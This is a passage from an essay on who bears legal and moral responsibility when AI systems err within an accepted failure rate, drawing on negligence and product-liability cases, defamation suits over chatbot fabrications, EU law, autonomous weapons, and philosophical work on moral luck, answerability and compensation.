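The leading British case on foreseeing harm began in Edinburgh in 1958. Post Office workers left a manhole open and unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp into the tent and knocked it into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. He fell in and suffered severe burns. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed in Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963). It held that the workers should have foreseen that a child might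 burn himself on a lamp, and that it made no difference that they could not have foreseen how the burns happened.

Under this rule, a careless defendant is liable for harm of a foreseeable type, even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The company could foresee that a patient would receive a wrong dose. It doesn't need to have foreseen that the patient would be Mrs Jones, or which unlikely token would lead to the error. Hilbert applies the same idea to AI developers in general. He writes that it is enough that a developer's decisions made "this *category* of output a foreseeable characteristic risk".

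A lot then depends on how broadly a court describes the category. In Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964), a cement cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that someone might have foreseen a splash, but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost. If the dose assistant told a depressed nurse how to kill herself, the company could similarly argue that it had foreseen wrong doses but not this kind of harm. A court that described the category as "dangerous advice" would reject that argument.

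The failure rate matters to a separate part of the negligence test, whether the defendant took enough care. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in thirty years. The club could foresee that balls would leave the ground again, but the House of Lords decided that the risk was too small for a reasonable club to have to prevent it. A company that shows its assistant errs very rarely can make the same argument, but if each error might kill someone, its error rate will have to be much lower than the rate at which balls left the ground.

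The rule also applies to people who use AI. In Mata v. Avianca, lawyers filed a brief in a US federal court that cited six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT. Restrepo and colleagues argue that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance, because several American bar associations now tell them to understand the limitations of generative AI before using it for clients. A lawyer who knows that models invent cases has to look up every citation, since she can't tell beforehand which ones are false. This conclusion doesn't depend on their doubtful calculation of when a model starts to fabricate, and they say that existing duties are enough. They also note that courts don't punish every unverified citation. The sanctions in Mata rested largely on the lawyers' insistence that the cases were real after the court had questioned them.

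### Can a good average show that a design is reasonable?

In many American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) applies this kind of test to self-driving cars. NYU Law, where Geistfeld teaches, says some crashes will still happen because the car's operating system malfunctions, and others "even when that system functions as designed".

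Geistfeld's argument is about crashes in which the system works as designed. Every car of a given model runs the same software, so the fleet resembles one driver with a very long record. If tests of that record show that the cars are safe enough overall, the design is reasonable, and a later crash doesn't prove otherwise. Suppose the cars crash 200 times over 100 million miles, and human drivers would have crashed 400 times. Anyone injured in one of those 200 crashes can point to something the car should have done differently, but the manufacturer can answer that no design avoids every crash and that this one avoids half of the crashes human drivers would have had.

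In his view, the manufacturer must still warn buyers about the remaining risk, comply with federal safety rules, and treat customers and bystanders equally when designing the car. A car that protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians would fail that last requirement, however good its overall safety record.

A wrong dose produced by random sampling fits Geistfeld's second kind of crash, because the assistant was working as designed when it drew the unlikely token. Under his approach, Mrs Jones would have to show that the assistant's design was unreasonable, and the company could use its test results in its defense.

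One objection is that a car can be safer than a human driver but less safe than a reasonable alternative. If a cheap software update would prevent 50 of the 200 crashes, the manufacturer ought to have installed it, even though its cars are already safer than human drivers. Another is that a good average can hide failures concentrated in one group, as with the phone system that failed every caller who stammered. Geistfeld's approach would therefore also need tests for separate groups, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs.

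An American jury gave weight to both objections, though in a case about driver assistance. In Benavides v. Tesla (2025), jurors in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving a driver who was using Autopilot. The claim concerned particular design choices, such as letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, so a good average safety record for the whole fleet would not have rebutted it.

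Regulators have been more willing than courts to adopt overall measures. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A 2022 EU regulation on automated driving systems suggests, as a guide only, a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system meets this limit. That would take 1,000 cars more than three years of driving day and night.

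In Tucker Ellis' interview with him, *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Geistfeld still defends a performance-based approach. Other writers want to abandon the search for defects in self-driving cars. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* predicts that defect law will become "inordinately difficult to apply" to these cars and proposes a no-fault compensation fund paid for by manufacturers.

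### Does "this system can make mistakes" cover a particular mistake?

A company also has to warn people about foreseeable risks if a reasonable warning would reduce them. Suppose the dose assistant shows "This assistant can make mistakes" under every answer. The nurse learns that the failure rate is above zero, but nothing about the answer in front of her, because the same warning appears under the 999 right answers.

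Walters v. OpenAI, decided in Georgia in May 2025, is the best-known ruling on whether such a notice protects the developer. Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it told him that it couldn't open the link. He tried again, and eventually it replied that the complaint accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, which Riehl established within 90 minutes. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

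One reason was that the court thought a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as a statement of "actual facts". But Riehl had received much more than a general notice. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) reports that the court also relied on warnings about this particular answer. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document, and that the complaint dated from after the period its knowledge covered. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he did not believe the accusation. The ruling therefore only weakly supports the idea that a general notice alone would be enough.

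The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach other courts much, since Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. But Goldman also points out, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that if the disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, suing over AI defamation is pointless. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects disclaimers to lose force as people trust AI more. A company that advertises its assistant as reliable enough for hospitals can hardly expect nurses to doubt every dose it suggests.

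A court in Munich took a much stricter view on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court rejected the argument that users should check what they read, because the overview looked like a complete answer and had no visible warning that it might be wrong. According to ASIS International, the court also found that a disclaimer advising users to verify the information was not enough.

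The Munich court held that the overview was Google's own content because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. It didn't ask whether Google could have foreseen the false statement. The publisher wanted an order to stop the statement, and German law doesn't require fault for that. Google has said it will appeal, and it defended the product by saying that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but the publisher complained about a single false statement, not the error rate.

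The order itself concerns particular outputs. Munich Regional Court I (2026) threatened Google with a fine for each violation. Google can't guarantee that a model which samples its answers will never repeat a statement, but it could comply by showing no overview when somebody searches for the publisher.

Other cases will test the effect of disclaimers when readers believed what they read. In a Minnesota lawsuit described by Quinn Emanuel, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that customers cancelled contracts because an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. The company is seeking more than $100 million. Unlike Riehl, a reader who cancels a contract because of such a statement has plainly believed it.

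### Declared accuracy and residual risk in European law

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that relies on statistical predictability. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as a risk profile does. Most of its accuracy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and regulated products.

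Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. The remaining risk, called the residual risk, must be acceptable for each hazard separately as well as overall, so a provider can't offset a lethal error about newborns with excellent answers about everyone else. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people where appropriate.

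The Act doesn't set a required level of accuracy. A provider could declare 99.9% accuracy for the dose assistant, and whoever checks its compliance would have to decide whether 1 wrong dose in 1,000 is acceptable. These articles don't require the provider to know which answer will be wrong, but Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that human supervisors can interpret its outputs and override them.

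According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed providers' high-risk duties under the Act to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, which would probably include a dose assistant that counts as a medical device.

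Injured people will have to rely on a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so declaring an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would not by itself make that rate acceptable.

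The preamble also contains a fairly direct answer to Matthias. It states that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. So the maker of his adaptive lift could not avoid liability by arguing that the lift had changed its own settings. The executive who missed his meeting would still get no compensation under the directive, which covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not lost business.

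Victims often can't prove what went wrong inside a model. The directive therefore lets courts presume a defect in some cases, such as when the product broke a mandatory safety rule or caused the damage through an obvious malfunction. If a company ignored its testing duties under the AI Act, a court could presume that its assistant was defective. Hilbert recommends a similar presumption for the United States. The company could rebut it by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

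A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany's highest civil court interpreted this defence under the old directive in 1995, in a case about a reusable mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The manufacturer could not find every cracked bottle, but everyone in the industry knew that some bottles cracked. The court rejected the manufacturer's argument because the defence covers only dangers that nobody knew about. If courts treat software the same way, a company that knows its model sometimes invents doses can't rely on the defence just because it couldn't detect a particular invented dose.

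The comparison with the bottle is imperfect because a judge can compare a cracked bottle with a sound one, whereas every copy of the dose assistant is the same and gives 1 wrong dose in 1,000. If a court treats the software as the product, it would have to decide whether an assistant with that error rate is safe enough. If it treats each answer as a separate product, like a bottle, every wrong dose is a defect. The directive's definition of a product supports the first reading, though a tenfold overdose might still look like an obvious malfunction.

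### When fault depends on a particular statement

American defamation law is less favourable to victims, especially famous ones. A private person usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of ill will.

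Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The Georgia court replied that this would make a publisher liable "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", whatever care it had taken. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had none. The ruling agrees with the principle Simons defends, that knowing your activity will injure someone doesn't make you careless. Goldman sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against its own industry, because as the largest company it more or less sets the standard and will probably always meet it.

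A failure rate could not help Walters prove actual malice. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), the ruling required evidence that someone at OpenAI was aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false. OpenAI had argued in a court filing that it knew nothing of Walters or of the statements that Riehl's prompts produced, and any developer can say the same about nearly every answer its model gives.

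But a rate could meet even this standard if it applied to a narrow enough class of answers. Suppose OpenAI had found that ChatGPT invented the contents 80% of the time when a user insisted on a summary of a link it couldn't open. Staff who knew this and left the model unchanged would have known that the next such summary would probably be false, even if they had never heard of Riehl or Walters. The case included no evidence of anything like this.

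Developers more often learn of a particular falsehood from a complaint. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), the activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. He says he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and that its legal department received written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared.

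On 24 July 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. It distinguished Walters, where nobody at OpenAI had any warning, and held that Starbuck might be able to show that the responsible people at Google knew what their tools were generating about him and did nothing. It also postponed deciding the effect of Google's disclaimers until there is evidence about what users saw.

Starbuck has only met a low standard. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the facts alleged are true and asks whether success is possible, even if it isn't likely. The contents of the two notices aren't known, and some of his evidence comes from statements Google's chatbot made about itself, including an "admission" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. If the chatbot invented criminal records, it could have invented that number too. At trial he would need clear and convincing evidence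 that particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and knowledge held elsewhere in the company wouldn't be enough.

If his account is right, though, the notices gave Google individualized knowledge, and it could have blocked answers about him without predicting their wording.

### Is a developer speaking if it doesn't know the words?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech, so whether it covers the output of an AI model affects which safety laws American legislators can pass. For example, a rule about what a chatbot may tell a suicidal teenager is much harder to defend in court if the chatbot's replies are protected speech.

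Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. On their theory, a conventional program's output can be its author's speech because the author knows what it will print, but a language model's output isn't its engineers' speech because they don't know which words it will produce for a particular user. Austin and Levy write that protecting this output would mean protecting speech "that a speaker does not know he has said". No court has adopted the theory. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, the judge said only that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output was speech.

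This is the same demand that Matthias makes of a person in control, and it has a similar weakness. Programmers often don't know what their conventional programs will produce either. Someone can write every line of a chess program and still be surprised by its moves. If speech certainty requires the author to foresee the output, many ordinary programs lack it, as language models do. If it requires only that the output follow from fixed rules, a model with a fixed seed and reproducible arithmetic has it, although nobody knows what the model will write.

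Hilbert suggests that human speakers, too, might not strictly know their words in advance. He cites research in which brain activity precedes a person's awareness of intending to act by a few hundred milliseconds. This objection is weaker than the one about chess programs, because the experiments concern simple movements and their interpretation is controversial.

Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, reaches the same result more simply. He argues that a model's output is unprotected at the moment of generation, because it isn't human speech, and that the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech without some connection to a user or listener. His argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the output. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* describes an article by Procaccini and Tam, who hold that the First Amendment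 does cover algorithms that shape content. Hilbert says that the case for protection rests partly on the rights of listeners. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, their users would lose access to that criticism, even if no engineer knew what it would say.

The theory could also work against developers in defamation cases. The actual malice standard comes from the First Amendment. A developer that avoids fault by insisting it didn't know what its model would output strengthens the argument that the output isn't the developer's own speech. If a court accepted that argument, the developer might lose the standard's protection.

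### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Somebody activates the weapon, and its sensors look for anything that matches a target description. The operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. They must also call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to each attack, so a good average over a whole war doesn't satisfy them.

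Suppose a weapon designed to attack military trucks mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 200 for a target. On a desert road with no civilian traffic, the commander can expect it to hit no civilians. At a border crossing where 2,000 civilian cars are queuing, she can expect it to attack ten of them if the error rate stays the same. She can't judge from the failure rate alone whether either attack is lawful. She also needs to know who will be in the area while the weapon is active, and whether the rate still holds there, since the tests may never have included a refugee convoy.

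She doesn't need to know which truck the weapon will hit. Artillery officers don't know exactly where each shell will land, but they know roughly how widely the shells scatter and can work out who is within range. The forecast the law requires here is still statistical, but it has to be for this place and time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has taken a position along these lines since 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on where, for how long and on what scale armies use them. Keeping a weapon within a small area for twenty minutes makes its possible effects much easier to foresee, even though it doesn't reveal which target the weapon will select.

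Some supporters of these weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argue that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Like Geistfeld's argument about cars, this is an argument about averages, and it could justify permitting a type of weapon without justifying a particular attack. It also assumes that tests can establish the average, although an enemy will try to confuse the weapon's sensors in ways the testers didn't think of.

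Governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and that any member can block a decision.

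The members agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument but left open whether it will be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Government experts would still have to decide how well a commander must be able to forecast an attack's effects before a weapon counts as predictable.

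## Who answers for a harm that falls within an accepted failure rate?

Suppose the dose assistant's company tests it carefully, finds that wrong doses get past its checks 7 times in every 100,000 answers, and tells the hospitals. The hospitals accept that rate because their staff gave 20 wrong doses in every 100,000 without the assistant. Over the next year the assistant gives a million answers, and 70 wrong doses get through, as forecast. One of them goes to Mrs Jones, who loses most of her hearing.

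Mrs Jones's injury is a residual harm, a harm that occurs even though the system ran at a failure rate people had accepted in advance. It is still open whether anyone deserves blame for it or owes her an answer, and who should pay. These questions can have different answers. A railway company may refund its passengers after a storm without having done anything wrong, and a driver may owe a bereaved family a visit even if he owes them no money.

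### Can an injury be nobody's fault?

A machine that exposes people only to an acceptable risk has no control gap by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's test. Mrs Jones's injury would then be a blameless accident, like one caused by a careful driver with the sun in her eyes. It wouldn't leave a responsibility gap either if nobody ought to be responsible for it. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that the movements of the planets leave no such gap, because nobody expects a person to be responsible for them.

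A company that meets its forecast may still be to blame for this particular injury. If the true rate is 7 in 100,000, the number of wrong doses in a million answers will often vary by chance between about 54 and 86, so a careless update that added ten errors could easily go unnoticed in the total. The company would have to replay Mrs Jones's question to find out whether her wrong dose was a chance error or the result of a flaw that its tests had missed.

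Suppose the replay finds no such flaw. Two equally careful companies each run an assistant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per answer of giving a fatal dose, and each assistant gives 100,000 answers a year. Each company has about a 37% chance of causing no deaths that year, so one could easily kill a patient while the other doesn't. Does the company that killed someone deserve more blame?

Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of case in his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), noting that people seem to judge one another partly by results that depend on chance. One of his examples is a lorry driver who runs over a child. If the driver had neglected his brakes, he will blame himself for the death, although he would have had little to reproach himself with if no child had been in the road. If he was not at all at fault, he will feel terrible but has no reason to blame himself. On this account, bad luck can make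 a fault count for more but can't turn careful conduct into a fault, so neither company would deserve blame.

David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), doubts that luck should affect how much people are punished, even when they are at fault. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses, and the law punishes Dee far more severely. But they were equally wicked, put their victims at equal risk and are equally dangerous to everyone else. Punishing Dee more wouldn't deter murder any better, because nobody who tries to kill makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. Lewis thinks calling the difference "moral luck" mostly names the problem without solving it.

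Lewis then constructs the best defence of the practice he can find. In his example, the state punishes every attempted murderer, whether or not the victim died, with a risk of death equal to the risk he imposed. Someone who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution. Lewis changes this lottery one step at a time. First the draw takes place before the trial, then a re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and finally the crime serves as its own re-enactment. The criminal now loses the lottery if his victim dies, which is roughly what already happens. On this defence, the death of Dee's victim counts as losing the draw and doesn't make Dee guiltier than Dum. Lewis suspects that such a lottery is unjust, but admits he can't say why.

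Damages for carelessness work in a similar way. If two developers skip the same essential test, only the one whose model hurts somebody has to pay, although both took the same risk. Lewis's argument suggests that they deserve equal blame. But it gives no reason to blame a careful developer, who has done nothing to deserve punishment, by lottery or otherwise.

Luck also matters less as use grows. If each of the two careful companies' assistants gave 100 million answers, each company would expect 1,000 deaths, and if the failures were independent, both totals would almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Lewis objects to treating a successful shot as proof of a more determined attempt, because one outcome is unreliable evidence. A thousand outcomes are much better evidence, so if one of two large developers in the same line of work causes twice as many deaths per answer as the other, luck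 is an unlikely explanation.

### Does anyone owe Mrs Jones an answer?

Kiener discusses another lorry driver, described by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Most people would be appalled if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this by arguing that the driver has "strict moral answerability". A person owes an answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault. The driver should tell the parents what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in the death. Unlike someone facing strict legal liability, he can avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

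Kiener bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to do what it required. A father who doesn't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver took every precaution, but the child he was trying to protect is dead, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Refusing would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of the case rather than a proof. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, hold that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't show any fault in his judgement.

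If Kiener is right, random sampling doesn't excuse the company, because his condition doesn't require anyone to have predicted the output. It also doesn't matter much that nobody can trace the error through the network, since a person can answer for a harm without a detailed technical account of it.

The condition covers a lot of people. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a car when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash, because a second person's involvement doesn't halve the first's responsibility. He excludes people whose work never came into play, such as the designer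 of a faulty backup system that would have caused the crash if something else hadn't caused it first.

Mrs Jones might therefore have a claim to an answer from the model's engineers, the testers, the managers who set the refusal threshold, the hospital's buyers and the nurse. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility and sees a dilemma in it, because Mrs Jones can't realistically question everyone, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unfair to them. He suggests that people can volunteer by declaring that they take responsibility, which lets others hold them to it without injustice. A company could arrange this before release by naming a person who will meet injured patients and who has access to the logs and the authority to order a replay.

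Mrs Jones would need a different answer from the driver's. Kiener assumes that the driver could not have foreseen the accident, so he can say that he did his best and that the rest was beyond his control. But the company forecast about 70 wrong doses and expects another 70 next year. To be honest with her, it would have to defend its failure rate of 7 in 100,000 by explaining why it went ahead at that rate, who agreed to it and what a lower one would have required.

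Kiener expects some readers to object that answering for a harm doesn't replace blame. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it isn't clear what blame would add, unless the inquiry uncovers a fault. That may be too quick, because someone can think wrongdoers deserve blame whether or not blaming them is useful. But if everybody involved in Mrs Jones's treatment took proper care, there is no wrongdoer to blame, so a critic would have to argue that accepting the failure rate was itself wrong.

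### A small risk beforehand and a grave loss afterwards

Mrs Jones could make that argument. Before the assistant answered, she faced a 7 in 100,000 chance of a wrong dose, and now she can barely hear. The strength of her complaint depends on whether we judge it by the risk she faced then or by the harm she has now suffered.

Philosophers have debated this within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if nobody could reasonably reject the rules that forbid it. The theory compares objections one person at a time and doesn't add them up, so a million people's slight inconvenience can't outweigh one person's death. But someone exposed to a small risk has only a weak objection beforehand, and a strong one afterwards if she is harmed. *Contractualism and Social Risk* (Johann Frick, 2015) defends judging beforehand, or *ex ante*, by discounting each person's possible loss by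 its probability. Others judge *ex post*, arguing that if somebody is practically certain to suffer the loss, her objection should count in full even though nobody can name her yet.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) compares judging a risk beforehand with judging it afterwards, using the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Jeb loses an arm when debris falls from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be hit. Before anyone is hurt, nobody's objection is strong enough to stop people from flying. Once Jeb has been hurt, his arm matters more than any passenger's trip, so the flights seem to be wrong, as would much of ordinary life by the same standard.

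Endörfer thinks that compensation rescues the second view. If Jeb receives enough money to make up for the injury, say $500,000, his objection no longer outweighs the passengers', and the flights can continue. The first view has trouble explaining why he should get that money at all, because a small payment to everyone beforehand seems just as good:

| | 50 cents to everyone beforehand | $500,000 to each person injured |
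|---|---|---|
| Expected value to each person under the flight paths | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected total cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| What Jeb has received after the accident | $0.50 | $500,000 |

Someone who is indifferent to risk and judges the schemes only beforehand has no reason to prefer either. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents.

A defender of the first view could reply that most people dislike risk and would insist on the $500,000 scheme. Endörfer answers that they would give it up for a large enough sum beforehand, such as $10,000, and that the cost to each person paying would often be small. His answer is weak at that figure, because paying $10,000 to ten million people costs $100 billion. If 100 million passengers share that cost, each pays $1,000, compared with 5 cents under the $500,000 scheme. His answer works much better if a few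 dollars would be enough.

The defender could also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured neighbour. Endörfer replies that if this help made up for Jeb's loss, judging afterwards would permit the flights too, and the first view would lose its main advantage. If the help covered only the trip to hospital, Jeb would still have good reason to complain.

Money can't make up for a death, but Endörfer says the second view can still permit an activity that causes deaths if it prevents a larger number of comparable harms. For example, ambulances that run red lights save more people than they kill. The dose assistant would qualify, because it prevents wrong doses for 13 in every 100,000 patients. A chatbot designed purely for entertainment would probably not qualify if its developer expected it to talk at least one user a year into suicide, because it wouldn't prevent any comparable harm.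 On Frick's view it might well be permissible, because each user's risk would be tiny. The two views therefore differ most on products that are enjoyable but unimportant and that occasionally cause a death.

Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of n people has roughly a 1 in n chance of suffering it, and treats this as near-certainty that someone will, though the chance of at least one victim is only 63%. Under any threshold of this kind, a product can become impermissible simply by gaining users, which conflicts with Simons's principle that scale alone doesn't make conduct worse.

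Both views become harder to apply when the same people always bear the failures. Suppose nobody has yet noticed that the automated phone system misdirects every caller who stammers. As far as the health service knows, each caller faces a 1% risk, so a caller who stammers seems to have only a weak objection. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for ignorance. On that view, a caller who stammers would have a full-strength objection from the start, which seems right. But the view could have an odd consequence for the dose assistant. If the company fixes the seed, each patient's result is already determined, so the objective risk to Mrs Jones might be 100%. If the draws were truly random, her risk would be tiny, although she couldn't tell the difference.

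Paying the misdirected callers afterwards would not make the phone system acceptable. Endörfer describes someone who aims a six-chambered gun holding five bullets at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and pays in full for any injury. People can object to the conduct itself, however much is paid, and he puts discrimination in the same category. Once the health service knows about the pattern, it has to repair the system or send those callers to a person. Compensation is better suited to harms that remain after the developer has dealt with the patterns it could find.

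### Who pays when nobody was careless?

Marino and Tamburrini would make the producer pay. They cite a legal maxim, *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda*, which means that whoever takes the benefits of an activity should also bear its burdens. On this principle, a producer owes compensation because it expects to profit, whether or not it could have foreseen the damage. This matters for learning machines because a producer can't use learning theory to rule out a rare but disastrous error. Society still has to decide which kinds of damage it can tolerate and how to share the cost. Marino and Tamburrini want scientists to assess the risks and a wider public to help make those decisions.

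Strict liability puts this into practice. Mrs Jones would have to show that the assistant's wrong dose injured her, but not that anyone was careless, and the company couldn't avoid liability by proving that it had been careful. She might still wait years for a judgment, and it can be hard to prove what caused an illness. Compensation funds try to solve both problems.

Hilbert describes two American compensation schemes, one for vaccine injuries and one for nuclear accidents. A tax on every dose funds the vaccine scheme, which for some claims presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless evidence shows otherwise. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. The nuclear scheme requires all operators to contribute to pooled insurance. An AI fund could combine the two approaches, with a charge on each use to cover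 ordinary claims and pooled contributions from developers to cover a bad update that injures thousands of people at once.

The fund would also need a rule for cases where the cause is uncertain. Hilbert mentions the American scheme for radiation exposure, which pays if the exposure was at least as likely as not to have caused the illness. Suppose 4 in 100 patients as ill as Mrs Jones lose their hearing anyway, and 10 in 100 do so after an overdose like hers. The overdose then accounts for 6 of those 10 cases, so there is a 60% chance it caused hers, and she would be paid. If 7 in 100 lost their hearing after an overdose, the chance would be 43% and she would get nothing.

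A measured failure rate lets the fund set its charge. Suppose that one wrong dose in ten injures a patient and that the average payment is $200,000. At 7 wrong doses in 100,000 answers, the fund would expect 0.7 injuries, costing $140,000, so it would need to charge $1.40 per answer plus its running costs. If the forecast were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the typical error in OpenAI's simulations, the true cost per answer would be either about 93 cents or $2.10. The fund could correct the charge as claims came in.

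A flat charge would give a developer little reason to improve its model. If the charge were based on each developer's failure rate, halving the rate would save the dose assistant's company 70 cents an answer. But a developer that measured its own rate could then save money by undercounting failures, so the fund should compare the reported rate with the claims it receives.

Hilbert regards such funds as a complement to liability for fault. One reason to keep both is that a fund can pay people without finding out what went wrong. If 40 of the year's 70 wrong doses came from the same flaw, quick settlements might leave it in place to injure more patients next year. The fund could require the company to hand over its logs and replay the questions, and could recover the money if the company had been careless. Mrs Jones would also learn whether she had encountered a rare error or a flaw that someone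 should have found.

Payment won't satisfy people who believe somebody must deserve blame for Mrs Jones's injury. They can still ask whether the company's directors and the hospitals' buyers were right to accept 7 wrong doses in 100,000. If a cheap change would have cut that to 2, the directors and buyers may well deserve blame. On Lewis's reasoning, they would deserve just as much blame if she had received the right dose.
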